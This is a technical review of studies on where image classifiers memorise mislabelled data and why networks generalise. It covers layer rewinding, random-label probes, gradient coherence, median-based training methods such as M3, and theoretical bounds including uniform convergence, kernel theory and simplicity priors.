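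The researchers also rewound layers, returning their weights to an earlier state, either one layer at a time or, for ResNet-50, in groups of blocks. Rewinding a final layer had little effect on how well the networks fitted the wrong labels, even though they had fitted fewer than 20% of those labels before epoch 30. The most important layers varied with the network and dataset. In ResNet-50 they were in the third group of blocks on CIFAR-10 and in the fourth on MNIST. Layers important for fitting wrong labels tended to be important for correct ones too.

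Rewinding a layer leaves it poorly matched to its neighbours, so the researchers also tried retraining it. They reset one layer of ResNet-9 to its starting weights, froze the rest and trained that layer only on correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retrained layer had not seen those images since its reset. The other layers must therefore have contained enough information to reproduce the wrong labels.

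Failing this test would not prove the opposite, because retraining can reach a different solution. For one layer on MNIST, accuracy on the wrong labels was over 70% at one point but ended below 10%.

The results on rewinding may be compatible with those for VGG-16, despite seeming to contradict them. The VGG-16 study emphasises accuracy on unseen images, while the later study measures whether the network still gives wrong labels to particular training images. Rewinding could improve accuracy on unseen images even if the network still gives those training images the wrong labels. The studies also used different datasets, proportions of wrong labels and lengths of training.

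The researchers removed individual neurons from ResNet-9 until its prediction for an image changed. In convolutional layers, they counted a whole channel as one neuron. At each step they chose the neuron whose removal they expected to worsen the prediction for that image most while preserving performance on others. Changing the prediction took an average of 5.1 removals for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The removed neurons were spread over several layers, with a similar distribution for both kinds of image.

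The smaller number of neurons may partly reflect fragile predictions. Baldock and colleagues found that networks separate the top two classes by a smaller margin for test images with greater prediction depth. If that also holds for mislabelled training images, removing a few neurons could change the prediction even if many had contributed to it. Comparing mislabelled and correctly labelled images with equal margins would help settle this.

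In another experiment, the researchers chose in advance where ResNet-9 should memorise. Some neurons in each layer were always active, while others were active only for particular training images. After training on CIFAR-10, switching off the image-specific neurons cut the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, while test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. This design can confine memorisation to chosen neurons, but the result is not evidence that ordinary training does so.

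### Predicting random labels from a network trained on real ones

A network's features can identify individual training images even when the network has been trained only on real labels. Becker and Risse (2024), in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, trained a 16-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and gave each image an additional random label from a set of ten. Separate output heads learned to predict this label from the network's final features, without affecting the rest of the network. Although each head was a single dense layer, accuracy on the random labels approached 100%.

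Becker and Risse also tested VGG16. Each head copied the last few layers of the network, so a larger head branched off earlier. With two possible random labels, accuracy rose steeply once the head had five to seven layers and so began among the convolutional layers. They interpret this as the point where information about individual images gives way to information about classes. But a larger head can also memorise more by itself. They widened the layers of a three-layer head and found no significant improvement, but this doesn't rule out an advantage from additional layers.

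*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) later extended the method to ImageNet. The network was a vision transformer with twelve blocks, and each image had one of 100,000 random labels. A single dense layer on the final features predicted about 70% of these labels correctly. The same layer failed when trained on the features of an untrained network, so the layer's size can't account for the result.

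Heads made of a single dense layer almost completely failed to fit random labels when attached after the first block, and did much better after later blocks. A single dense layer can use only information that is already in a simple form, so this failure doesn't mean that the first block's output lacks details of individual images. In VGG16, heads that started earlier did better because they were also larger. The pattern also varied between tasks. In a language model trained to classify questions, accuracy peaked at the seventh of twelve layers.

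When Becker and colleagues penalised the transformer for features that let the last head succeed, accuracy fell at that head but rose in layers 2 to 6. So the training objective can change where this method detects memorisation.

A head's success on random labels shows that the features distinguish the images, but not that the network memorised their real labels. On CIFAR-100, a head's accuracy for an image had a correlation of only 0.08 with a standard memorisation score, which compares how well networks classify the image with and without it in the training set. It would also be useful to train a new head on unseen images with random labels. If that head did equally well, the method would be measuring how detailed the features are rather than what the network had memorised.

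### AlexNet's first layer on noise images

AlexNet's first-layer gradients were close to the orthogonal limit on noise, but the studies of photographs found most of the effect of random labels in later layers. The difference between the images can explain this. If the pixels of a noise image are independent and have equal variance, Σₓ is a multiple of the identity matrix and no pattern varies more than another. The theorem of Maennel and colleagues then implies that first-layer weights trained on Gaussian noise have no preferred direction, on average over many runs.

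This does not mean that first-layer gradients must agree on photographs with random labels. Take a single filter and one patch xᵢ per image, and suppose that the error reaching the filter is δᵢ = +1 or −1 at random. The average gradient is

g = (1/m) · (δ₁x₁ + … + δₘxₘ).

On average, the products between different images cancel because their signs are random, so the expected m-coherence is 1. But for patches with mean zero, the covariance of g is Σₓ/m, so the random steps are largest along the patterns that vary most in the images. The filter can therefore learn patch statistics without net agreement between examples. In a real network, the errors soon depend on the images, so some agreement could develop.

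None of the probing or rewinding experiments described here used noise images, so the claim that AlexNet's first layer helps to memorise them is still an inference. Freezing that layer at its starting weights and training the other layers on noise images would test the claim.

### Whether ResNet-50's memorisation is less local

These experiments give little support to Chatterjee and Zielinski's conjecture that memorisation is less local in ResNet-50. The most direct evidence comes from rewinding ResNet-50 trained with 10% wrong labels. Different groups of blocks mattered most on different datasets, which is evidence against a fixed location for memorisation but doesn't show that it is spread evenly through the network. Wrong labels produced large gradients throughout ResNet-9 and the vision transformer as well as ResNet-50.

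Comparisons between plain and residual networks don't support the conjecture either. Permuted labels became separable in the last two measured layers of ResNet-18 and the last three of AlexNet, so by this measure memorisation was no more spread out in the residual network. The encoders of ResNet-18 and VGG11 gave similar results in the experiments with augmentation.

The CIFAR-100 comparison also does not support the suggestion that residual networks are harder to overfit. With the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size, AlexNet needed many more epochs than ResNet-18 to memorise the permuted labels. However, the version of AlexNet used there had less than half as many parameters as ResNet-18 and no batch normalisation, and either difference could have slowed it down. The result may therefore not hold for the full AlexNet and ResNet-50.

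## What happens when weak gradient directions are suppressed

Coherence is higher on photographs than on noise, but the two kinds of data also differ in other ways, such as how quickly the loss falls. These measurements can't show that agreement between gradients causes a network to generalise, because some other property of the data could cause both. Removing weak gradient directions during training is a stronger test. If those directions cause memorisation, the network should memorise less without them when the images, architecture and number of steps stay the same.

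Chatterjee took the idea from random forests, which combine many decision trees. Like a single tree, a forest can fit random labels, but it stops overfitting if each branch must hold a minimum number of examples. The equivalent in gradient descent is to move a parameter only when the change would lower the loss on several examples.

### Winsorised gradient descent

Winsorising is a statistical method that limits the influence of outliers by replacing extreme values with less extreme ones. Chatterjee applied it to each parameter separately. A training step has four parts:

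1. Compute the gradient of each example in the mini-batch.
2. For parameter j, find the c-th percentile lⱼ and the (100 − c)-th percentile uⱼ of the examples' gradient entries.
3. Raise every entry below lⱼ to lⱼ, and lower every entry above uⱼ to uⱼ.
4. Average the clipped entries and update the parameter with the result.

For a batch of m examples, the update is

wⱼ ← wⱼ − η · (1/m) · Σᵢ min(max(gᵢⱼ, lⱼ), uⱼ).

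Setting c = 0 gives ordinary SGD, and c = 50 gives the median. In a batch of 100, c = 2 clips the two largest and two smallest entries. If only two examples have a nonzero entry for some parameter, both entries become zero and the parameter does not change. If all 100 entries are similar, clipping hardly changes their average.

The toy datasets show the extreme case, c = 50. In the "real" set, each private weight has a nonzero entry in only one of the four examples, so its median gradient is zero. The four gradients agree on the shared weight, so training ends with the weights at (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which predicts the held-out target exactly. In the "random" set, every median is zero and the weights never change. The generalisation gap is zero for both sets, but for the random set this is only because the model has learned nothing.

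Chatterjee predicted that a larger c would reduce overfitting but also make the training set harder to fit, and that a small c would only slow overfitting. Chatterjee tested this on MNIST with a dense network that had three hidden layers of 256 units, trained for 60,000 steps in batches of 100. The experiments shuffled the labels of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images and set c to 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8.

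The results matched the predictions. When c was 2 or more, training accuracy never rose above the share of correct labels, and with strong clipping it could fall well below that share. Clipping also slowed training much more on fully shuffled labels than on true ones.

The ordinary gap between training and test accuracy is misleading here, because the test labels are all correct. On the half-shuffled training set, where about 55% of the labels are correct, a network that recognised every digit and memorised nothing would score 55%. It would score 100% on the test set, a gap of −45 points. Chatterjee therefore measured overfitting as

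training accuracy − [ε/10 + (1 − ε) · test accuracy],

where ε is the share of shuffled labels. The bracket gives the training accuracy of a network that recognises training digits no better than new ones. For the network in the example, overfitting is zero. By this measure, overfitting grew more slowly as c increased.

Networks overfit little on MNIST with true labels. In *Weak and Strong Gradient Directions*, Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee (2020) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-32, which overfits even with true labels. They clipped the two or four most extreme gradient entries at each end in batches of 32. More clipping reduced the gap between training and test accuracy. Mild clipping did not significantly change test accuracy, so the gap shrank mainly because the network fit the training images less closely. With fully random labels, clipping two entries at each end stopped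 the network from learning its training set at all.

### M3, the median of three micro-batches

Winsorising requires a separate gradient for every example. For ResNet-50, storing these for a batch of 256 images would take about 26 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and batch normalisation leaves the per-example gradients undefined anyway. Zielinski and colleagues therefore introduced M3, which needs only batch gradients:

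1. Draw three small batches, called micro-batches.
2. Compute the average gradient of each micro-batch at the current weights.
3. For each parameter, take the middle one of the three values.
4. Update the parameter with that value.

If the three values are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.9, averaging would use 0.8 and M3 uses 0.3.

Zielinski and colleagues explain the effect by treating each example's gradient as a shared part plus a private part. They assume that the private parts of different examples involve different parameters. A parameter that matters to only one example then has a nonzero gradient in at most one of the three micro-batches, so the median is zero. The shared part is the same in all three, so the median leaves it unchanged.

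In a real network, the parts of the gradient specific to each example overlap, so the median may remove much less. If the values for a parameter vary symmetrically around their mean, the median of three equals that mean on average over many steps, and M3 moves the parameter about as far as averaging does. M3 suppresses a direction when a few examples give it large values and the rest give it values near zero. Larger micro-batches even out these differences, making M3 more like ordinary SGD.

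### ResNet-50 on photographs and noise

Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50 with M3 for 90 epochs, using micro-batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.20. For comparison, they repeated the training with the average of the three gradients instead of the median, which amounts to ordinary SGD. The training images were ImageNet photographs, a version with half the photographs replaced by Gaussian noise, or noise alone. They report the gaps between training and test accuracy for the first two datasets, and the test accuracies below are the training accuracies minus those gaps.

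| Training images | Method | Training accuracy | Gap, in points | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Averaging | about 100% | 47.15 | about 53% |
| Photographs | M3 | almost 100% | 43.34 | below 57% |
| Half noise | Averaging | about 100% | 77.13 | about 23% |
| Half noise | M3 | just under 50% | 25.90 | about 24% at most |
| All noise | Averaging | about 100% | about 100 | chance |
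| All noise | M3 | close to zero | close to zero | chance |

On photographs, M3 slowed training slightly once the network had learned about half of the images. The gap between training and test accuracy was 3.81 points smaller with M3 than with averaging. Test accuracy improved only if M3 lowered final training accuracy by less than 3.81 points. This is likely, but the improvement would still be small.

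With half the images replaced by noise, M3 reduced the gap between training and test accuracy by 51 points, almost entirely by lowering training accuracy. It therefore kept the network from memorising noise, but raised test accuracy by at most about one point. Evidently, memorising some 640,000 noise images had barely lowered the ordinary network's test accuracy.

### Whether the median slows all learning

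The half-noise run makes it unlikely that M3 fails to fit noise simply because the median slows training down. Networks take longer to fit noise than photographs even with averaging, so a slower method could run out of epochs before fitting the noise. But both kinds of image were in the same training run, with the same network and learning rate, and M3 learned the photographs well but not the noise. Averaging learned both almost equally well in the same 90 epochs. M3 delayed learning on photographs only slightly, and an equal delay on noise would not have prevented the network from fitting it. The run doesn't show whether M3 would eventually fit the noise if training lasted much longer.

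Noise images also look nothing like photographs, so the median might affect them differently for reasons unrelated to agreement. Zielinski and colleagues had avoided this problem by randomising labels instead. They trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with 0%, 50% or 100% random labels, using M3 and RM3, a variant that needs less computation because it takes the median of the current mini-batch gradient and the previous two. RM3 produced a smaller gap than SGD at all three noise levels, and M3 produced an even smaller one. At 50% noise, the network trained with RM3 learned the correctly labelled photographs but not the mislabelled ones. Averaging the same three gradients instead of taking their median gave almost exactly the same behaviour as SGD, so the use of earlier gradients can't explain the effect.

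RM3 reduced the generalisation gap, but it also failed to fit many unusual photographs with correct labels. The researchers graded each ImageNet image by how many of eight ResNet-18 networks, each trained to 50% accuracy, misclassified it. They then trained another network with RM3 on the true labels, and it fitted 99.15% of the images that all eight networks had classified correctly but only 61.01% of those that all eight had misclassified. The results for all the groups combine to about 84% of the training set, whereas SGD fitted every image. About four-fifths of the images that RM3 failed to fit were in the hardest group.

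Zielinski and colleagues also used ordinary SGD to train three architectures on data with label noise: ResNet-18, Inception V3 and VGG-13, a plain network that ends in dense layers as AlexNet does. All three learned correctly labelled photographs faster than mislabelled ones, and their curves were very similar. But the M3 and RM3 experiments used only residual networks.

As the share of wrong labels rose in these runs, the networks took longer to learn the correctly labelled photographs and, less expectedly, the mislabelled ones too. The researchers suspected that features learned from correct labels help a network memorise wrong ones. To test this, they trained ResNet-18 on fully random labels. It reached 90% training accuracy in 62 epochs when it started from weights trained on the true labels, and in 81 epochs when it started from random weights. A network can therefore use features it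 learned from common patterns when it memorises random labels.

### Cost and instability

M3 took about 30% longer to run than SGD because the researchers processed the three micro-batches one after another. RM3 added less than 1%.

Both methods made training less stable, particularly when few labels were wrong, so Zielinski and colleagues switched off momentum. In the half-noise experiment with ResNet-50, M3 was stable at a learning rate of 0.20 but not at 0.1. The micro-batch size must also be chosen carefully, because small micro-batches make batch normalisation statistics unreliable.

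With heavy winsorising, accuracy on MNIST rose and then fell. Chatterjee attributes this partly to clipped steps, which may not lower the average loss. Chatterjee and Zielinski later suggested that removing weak directions might strengthen the feedback between layers in strong directions, but they were unsure of the cause.

### Other methods that filter gradients

Other researchers have filtered out disagreement in different ways. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, compare averaging to a logical "or", because it keeps a direction that helps any of the examples. Their alternative, the AND-mask, keeps an entry of the average gradient only if enough of the separate gradients have the same sign there. With d gradients and a threshold τ between 0 and 1, the condition for parameter j is

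|Σᵢ sign(gᵢⱼ)| ≥ τd.

The mask prevented training from converging on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the researchers report a similar effect when only some labels were wrong. They proved that for independent Gaussian gradients, which have no common direction, the expected squared length of the masked gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of gradients, d, grows. With ordinary averaging it shrinks only in proportion to 1/d. In a numerical check with 3,000 parameters, a mask that required 80% agreement removed the whole gradient whenever there were more than 100 examples.

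A rule that strict could also block useful learning. Even with true labels, average agreement in gradient sign reached only about 56% in the measurements of gradient signal-to-noise ratio on CIFAR images.

*Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization* (Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer, 2024) compares the gradients of whole micro-batches. Its method starts with one randomly chosen micro-batch gradient and adds another only if its cosine distance from the running sum is below a threshold. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine, so orthogonal gradients have a distance of 1. If no other gradient qualifies, the method skips the step.

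The threshold was based on a ResNet-18 that completely memorised noise images. After the first few iterations, the distance between its micro-batch gradients stayed above 0.99. With micro-batches of the usual 100 images and gradients of similar length, this corresponds to an m-coherence below about 6 in a sample of 50,000, in line with ResNet-50's values on noise. AlexNet's peak of 40 on noise would correspond to a distance of about 0.93, so a threshold of 0.99 would not have stopped it from memorising at that point. M3 might do better there because it treats each parameter separately, so it could suppress the disagreeing gradients in AlexNet's first layer even while those in the dense layers agree.

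Chaubard and colleagues report that filtering improved validation accuracy by between 0.2% and 18% on CIFAR-100 and on a version of it with human labelling mistakes. This improvement is better evidence of generalisation than a smaller gap between training and validation accuracy, because a looser fit to the training set can't produce it. But they searched for the best threshold in each experiment, which favours the filtered runs.

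*Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics* (2026) tests removing from each gradient the part that points along the current weights, a restriction unrelated to agreement between examples. If this also reduces memorisation, then showing that a constraint reduces memorisation is not by itself evidence for the coherent-gradients account.

### Which examples a network learns first

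If gradient agreement drives learning, most training steps should help an example that has a lot in common with others, and the network should learn it early. Coherence measurements in ResNet-50 fit this prediction for both easy and hard photographs, and for both correct and wrong labels.

The same photographs were also easy for both AlexNet and ResNet-50. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) reports that various architectures learn the same data in the same order, though at different speeds. *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training* (Kishida and Nakayama, 2019) found that easy images look alike, while hard ones are visually diverse.

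A shared order could also mean that some photographs are easy in themselves. AlexNet took similar times to fit single easy and hard photographs, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation. *Let's Agree to Agree* provides better evidence by showing that some examples were easy in one dataset and hard in another.

The order in which networks learn images may not depend only on the labels. *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021) reports that networks trained on random labels also come to agree on which images they have learned, although more slowly than networks trained on true labels. The paper notes that this contradicts an earlier study that found no such agreement.

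Chatterjee and Zielinski used their easy and hard subsets of ImageNet to test another explanation, that SGD tries simple functions before complicated ones. On that view, easy images lie far from the boundaries between classes, where even a simple function classifies them correctly, and hard images lie close to the boundaries. A network trained only on hard images should then place the boundaries well and classify easy images correctly. But a ResNet-50 trained on hard images classified only 17% of the easy test images correctly, compared with 71% for one trained on easy images.

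Zielinski and colleagues had obtained a different result with ResNet-18:

| Training subset | Accuracy on easy test images | Accuracy on hard test images |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85% | 17% |
| Hard | 44% | 21% |

Here the 17% is for the opposite direction, from easy to hard. The experiments used different networks, and the earlier one used one training run instead of eight to sort the images, so both figures may be correct. Still, 44% is much weaker evidence against the idea that SGD tries simple functions first. The ResNet-18 trained on hard images even did better on easy test images than on hard ones.

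In *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021) found the same asymmetry on CIFAR-10. They measured an image's difficulty by how much a network's loss on it depended on having trained on it. Training a VGG-11 network on hard images also improved it substantially on easy ones, but training on easy images barely helped with hard ones. Kishida and Nakayama found that hard examples tend to contribute more to generalisation, although removing many easy ones did harm. These results make it more of a concern that RM3 fails to learn hard images, since they may be among the most useful.

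Liu, Lin and Jaggi also concluded that networks learn easy examples and the rest simultaneously, but learn the easy ones faster. They dispute the common description that networks learn easy examples first and memorise the rest afterwards. They gave 20,000 MNIST images random labels and trained a network with one hidden layer. Test accuracy peaked at around epoch 20, when the network had fitted the real labels but hardly any of the random ones. However, accuracy on the randomly labelled images had risen slightly since the first epochs.

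This fits the coherent-gradients account, in which every training step moves the weights somewhat along weak directions. Like Chatterjee, they found that easy examples had more similar gradients, and gave this as the reason networks learn those examples faster.

Their other evidence for simultaneous learning is less conclusive. They measured how far each example's gradient pointed along the mini-batch gradient, and the average was higher for difficult examples throughout training. But the mini-batch gradient includes the example's own gradient, which tends to be long when the network gets the example wrong. A difficult example can therefore score highly even if no other gradient in the batch points in a similar direction, and later batches may undo the improvement.

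## The debate over why deep networks generalise

Gradient agreement is one of several properties that might explain why a network generalises on real labels and not on random ones. Researchers have also proposed small weights, flat regions of the loss, and a preference for simple functions. Some of these are closely related to gradient agreement.

### What the random-label result rules out

A traditional explanation for a small generalisation gap is that the model can represent only a limited range of functions. Rademacher complexity measures that range by how well the functions can match random labels. Toss a coin for each of m examples to give it a label σᵢ of +1 or −1. The complexity of a class F of functions is then

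R(F) = E[max over f in F of (1/m) · (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₘf(xₘ))],

where E averages over the coin tosses. If the functions output +1 or −1, R is 0 when F contains a single function and 1 when F can match every labelling. Bounds on the generalisation gap grow with R, and at R = 1 they allow any gap at all.

This definition closely resembles the random-label experiment. Zhang and colleagues point out that networks that fit random labels must have R close to 1, so the bound is useless for them. The VC dimension, the largest number of examples on which a class can produce every labelling, fails to give a useful bound for the same reason. The result also rules out uniform stability, the label-independent form of stability behind the 2016 bound.

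Explanations that depend on the data, or on which functions training finds, remain possible. The weaker form of stability that equals the generalisation gap could also explain generalisation, although Zhang and colleagues note that it has been hard to use. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, quotes a test they proposed in a later version of their paper: a measure that is the same on real and randomised data can't explain generalisation. Coherence passes this test within each network, though AlexNet's peak coherence on noise matched ResNet-50's on photographs.

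### The argument against uniform convergence

Uniform convergence bounds limit the difference between training and test error for every function in a class F at once. One way to rescue this traditional approach is to shrink F to the functions that gradient descent reaches. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that even the smallest such class can be too large for these bounds to explain generalisation.

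Nagarajan and Kolter first checked how existing bounds on generalisation error change with the number of training examples, m. They trained a five-layer dense network on MNIST, one example at a time, until it classified 99% of the training digits by a wide margin. Test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, but the bounds rose as m^0.68. The bounds depend on how far the weights move from their starting values, and that distance also grew with m. The bounds scaled better with m when the network was trained on larger batches.

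They then proved that uniform convergence fails for a particular linear classifier. Each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second is Gaussian noise in D dimensions, with an average squared length of 32 and D much larger than m. Training starts from zero and adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The trained classifier's score for the correct label is then about

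- 4 on a new example,
- 4 + 32 = 36 on a training example,
- 4 − 32 = −28 on a training example with its noise reversed.

The first part of the input contributes the 4. On a training example, the noise that the classifier has learned contributes another 32. On a new example, the noise adds only a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D), or about 1 if D is 1,000 times m. So the classifier is right about nearly all new examples, but it misclassifies every training example whose noise has been reversed.

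Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is as likely to occur as the original. A uniform convergence bound must hold for every pairing of a likely training set with a classifier trained on another. It must therefore allow a gap of almost 100%, although the real test error is close to zero.

The same failure occurred in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, which learned to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1. Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of the moved points, while its error on random test points fell steadily as the training set grew.

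These examples show that uniform convergence can fail, but Nagarajan and Kolter only conjecture that it fails for similar reasons in ordinary deep networks. Their proof covers two-sided bounds, which also limit how far training error can exceed test error. It doesn't cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats this qualification.

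Chatterjee and Zielinski reply that their argument uses stability instead of uniform convergence, so this objection doesn't apply. Nagarajan and Kolter also suggest stability as a promising alternative. But avoiding the objection doesn't make the coherence bound any tighter.

The linear example also shows a limit of coherence, because nearly orthogonal gradients can accompany excellent test accuracy. Each example's gradient has a shared part with squared length 4/m and a private part with squared length of about 32, so the m-coherence is about 1 + 4/32 = 1.125, barely above the orthogonal limit. Only a ninth of the score gained on training examples (4 out of 36) carries over to new ones, but that is enough to classify almost all of them correctly. This is possible if the private parts occupy so many dimensions that they don't interfere with new examples.

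### Small weights and flat minima

In over-parameterised linear regression, many sets of weights fit the data. Gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, because each step only adds multiples of the training inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this bias towards small weights acts as a hidden form of regularisation. They also found that kernel methods, which are linear models built on fixed features, can generalise well on small image datasets without explicit regularisation.

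On the toy datasets, the size of the weights does distinguish learning from memorising. The fitted weights have a squared length of 0.8 on the "real" set and 4 on the "random" one. But weight size and gradient agreement are hardly competing explanations here, because one shared weight can fit all four "real" examples, which is why small weights suffice and why the gradients agree.

Chatterjee and Zielinski object that small weights leave open the main question of why gradient descent finds them on real data and not on random data. Rescaling a ReLU network can also change the size of its weights without changing the function. The smallest weights are not always best, either. On the "real" set, the median gradient leads to weights with a squared length of 1, compared with 0.8 for the smallest weights, and these larger weights predict the held-out target exactly.

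A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. Wilson argues that the link between flatness and generalisation is more than a coincidence, because flatter solutions are easier to compress and tend to leave more room between classes. Wilson accepts that flatness can't be the only factor, since rescaling the weights can change how flat a minimum is.

Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that how the minima of different examples relate to each other matters more than how flat they are. Replacing one example changes nothing if every example has a sharp minimum at the same weights, but it moves the solution if the examples have flat minima in different places. They add that flatness can't explain generalisation in linear regression, where the curvature is the same everywhere, so good and bad solutions are equally flat.

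Agreement can even make a minimum sharper. In a linear model with squared loss, curvature is greatest in the directions that many examples' gradients share. The largest curvature is 1.25 on the "real" toy dataset and 0.25 on the "random" one, so the minimum is sharper on the dataset where the model generalises. Researchers usually compare the flatness of two solutions on the same data, and this example doesn't count against doing that.

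### Kernel theory

A very wide network can fit its training data while its weights barely move, which is called the kernel regime. The gradient of the network's output for each example then stays almost constant and serves as that example's fixed features. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses this to predict the effect of random labels.

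They analysed a ReLU network with one hidden layer, training only the first layer's weights with squared loss. H is the table of dot products between the output gradients of all pairs of examples. For a very wide network and inputs of length 1, its entries depend only on the images:

Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ · (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / 2π.

Let y be the list of labels, and let H have eigenvectors v₁, …, vₘ with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₘ. After t steps with learning rate η, the total squared error is approximately

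(1 − ηλ₁)²ᵗ (v₁·y)² + … + (1 − ηλₘ)²ᵗ (vₘ·y)².

A network quickly fits the part of the labels that lies along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue, because many examples have similar gradients in that direction. Arora and colleagues calculated these parts for two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR. True labels lay mostly along the leading eigenvectors, whereas random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors, including those with tiny eigenvalues. This explains why random labels take longer to fit. When the researchers constructed labels along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, training was extremely slow.

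The same quantities give a bound on test error, whose main term is

√(2C/m), with C = (v₁·y)²/λ₁ + … + (vₘ·y)²/λₘ.

C can be computed before training. It was much larger for random labels than for true ones, and it rose with test error as the share of random labels increased. On the toy datasets, the corresponding calculation gives the squared lengths of the fitted weights. For the "real" set, H has eigenvalues 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the labels lie entirely along the first eigenvector, so C = 4/5 = 0.8. For the "random" set, all the eigenvalues are 1, so C = 4.

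Coherence uses the same table in a different way. With squared loss, an example's loss gradient is its output gradient multiplied by −rᵢ, where rᵢ is the label minus the output. It follows that

mα = (sum of rᵢrⱼHᵢⱼ over all i and j) / (sum of rᵢ²Hᵢᵢ over all i).

For the toy datasets this gives 20/8 = 2.5 and 4/4 = 1, as before. The numerator of m-coherence multiplies each part of the remaining error by its eigenvalue, whereas C divides each part of the labels by the corresponding eigenvalue. Coherence therefore depends mainly on the part the network is fitting quickly, while C depends heavily on the parts that are hardest to fit, where a few wrong labels have the most effect. A single value of α can hide this difference.

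If the labels are random signs and the outputs start at zero, the product of two examples' labels averages to zero, so the expected m-coherence at the start is exactly 1, however similar the output gradients are. In the model of Arora and colleagues, coherence can only fall from there, because the error along the leading eigenvectors disappears first. Yet Chatterjee and Zielinski saw coherence rise before it fell, even on random data. A rise requires something this model lacks, such as output gradients of unequal length, a different loss or features that change during training.

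Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that kernel theory only replaces the original question with that of why the kernel model generalises on real data but not on random data. Arora and colleagues answer that question for their network. A more serious objection is that ordinary networks may not behave like kernel models. Chatterjee and Zielinski cite experiments in which networks performed worse when their weights hardly changed. The theorem about training speed also requires the number of hidden units to grow at least as the seventh power of the number of examples, which is far more than any real network has.

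The bound on test error is itself a uniform convergence bound, because it limits the Rademacher complexity of networks close to the starting weights. The objection from random labels does not apply to it, because the distance the weights must move depends on the labels.

### A soft preference for simple solutions

Wilson argues that researchers never needed to rethink generalisation. A model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still generalise if it is biased towards simple solutions among those that fit. Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on its coefficients that increases with the power of x. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise.

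An old bound makes this precise. Before seeing the data, assign each possible function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The bound includes the weight P(h) of the function h that training finds, but not the number of functions. If shorter descriptions get more weight, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C for a function that fits in a file of C bits.

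For 50,000 images and 95% confidence, the square root adds ten percentage points if the file has about 1,400 bits (under 180 bytes). Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes at least 166,000 bits, which makes the square root greater than 1. The bound therefore distinguishes random labels from labels that have a short description. Wilson reports that a refined version guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a model with millions of parameters.

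Such a guarantee applies to the function that the compressed file represents, so it doesn't cover the original network if compression changes the network's predictions. Similarly, Nagarajan and Kolter point out that removing the noise part of their linear classifier gives a simple classifier with a good bound, but that this bound can't extend to the original. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, a related family that can average over many networks, are almost useless in their examples.

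Chatterjee and Zielinski object that PAC-Bayes bounds typically cover only randomised collections of networks. Wilson calls this a misconception and says the bounds can also cover a single trained network.

Evidence that generalisation doesn't depend on gradient descent is a greater challenge to the gradient account. Wilson describes fitting a Gaussian process, a method that puts probabilities directly on functions, to CIFAR-10 with some labels altered. It fitted every training label and still generalised reasonably well, though accuracy fell steadily as more labels were altered. Wilson also cites researchers who drew random weights until a network fitted its training data. That network generalised about as well as one trained with SGD. This method can only work on small problems, because random weights almost never fit a large training set.

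*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) offers a reason why random weights might do so well. It argues that far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, and gives evidence from small logical functions and from networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. If this is right, any training method that fits the data is likely to find a simple function.

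These results make it unlikely that networks can generalise only through gradient agreement. Chatterjee and Zielinski don't claim that they do, since they take their inspiration from decision trees. The simplicity account explains the process of training less well, because it gives no step-by-step reason why a network learns some examples before others or why suppressing weak gradient directions stops it from fitting noise. The two accounts may be compatible, because a network whose weights move mainly in a few shared directions should also be easier to compress.

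### Training without random batches

Another explanation, which many researchers believe, is that the randomness of SGD's mini-batches steers training towards solutions that generalise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this by computing every step from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The table gives validation accuracy, and each full-batch row adds to the training setup of the row above it.

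| Training method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 95.70% | 95.65% | 94.42% |
| Full batch, 300 steps | 75.42% | 55.03% | 46.95% |
| 3,000 steps and a gentler schedule | 87.36% | 85.12% | 89.36% |
| Limit on gradient length | 93.85% | 92.55% | 92.55% |
| Gradient penalty and higher learning rate | 95.68% | 96.06% | 93.91% |

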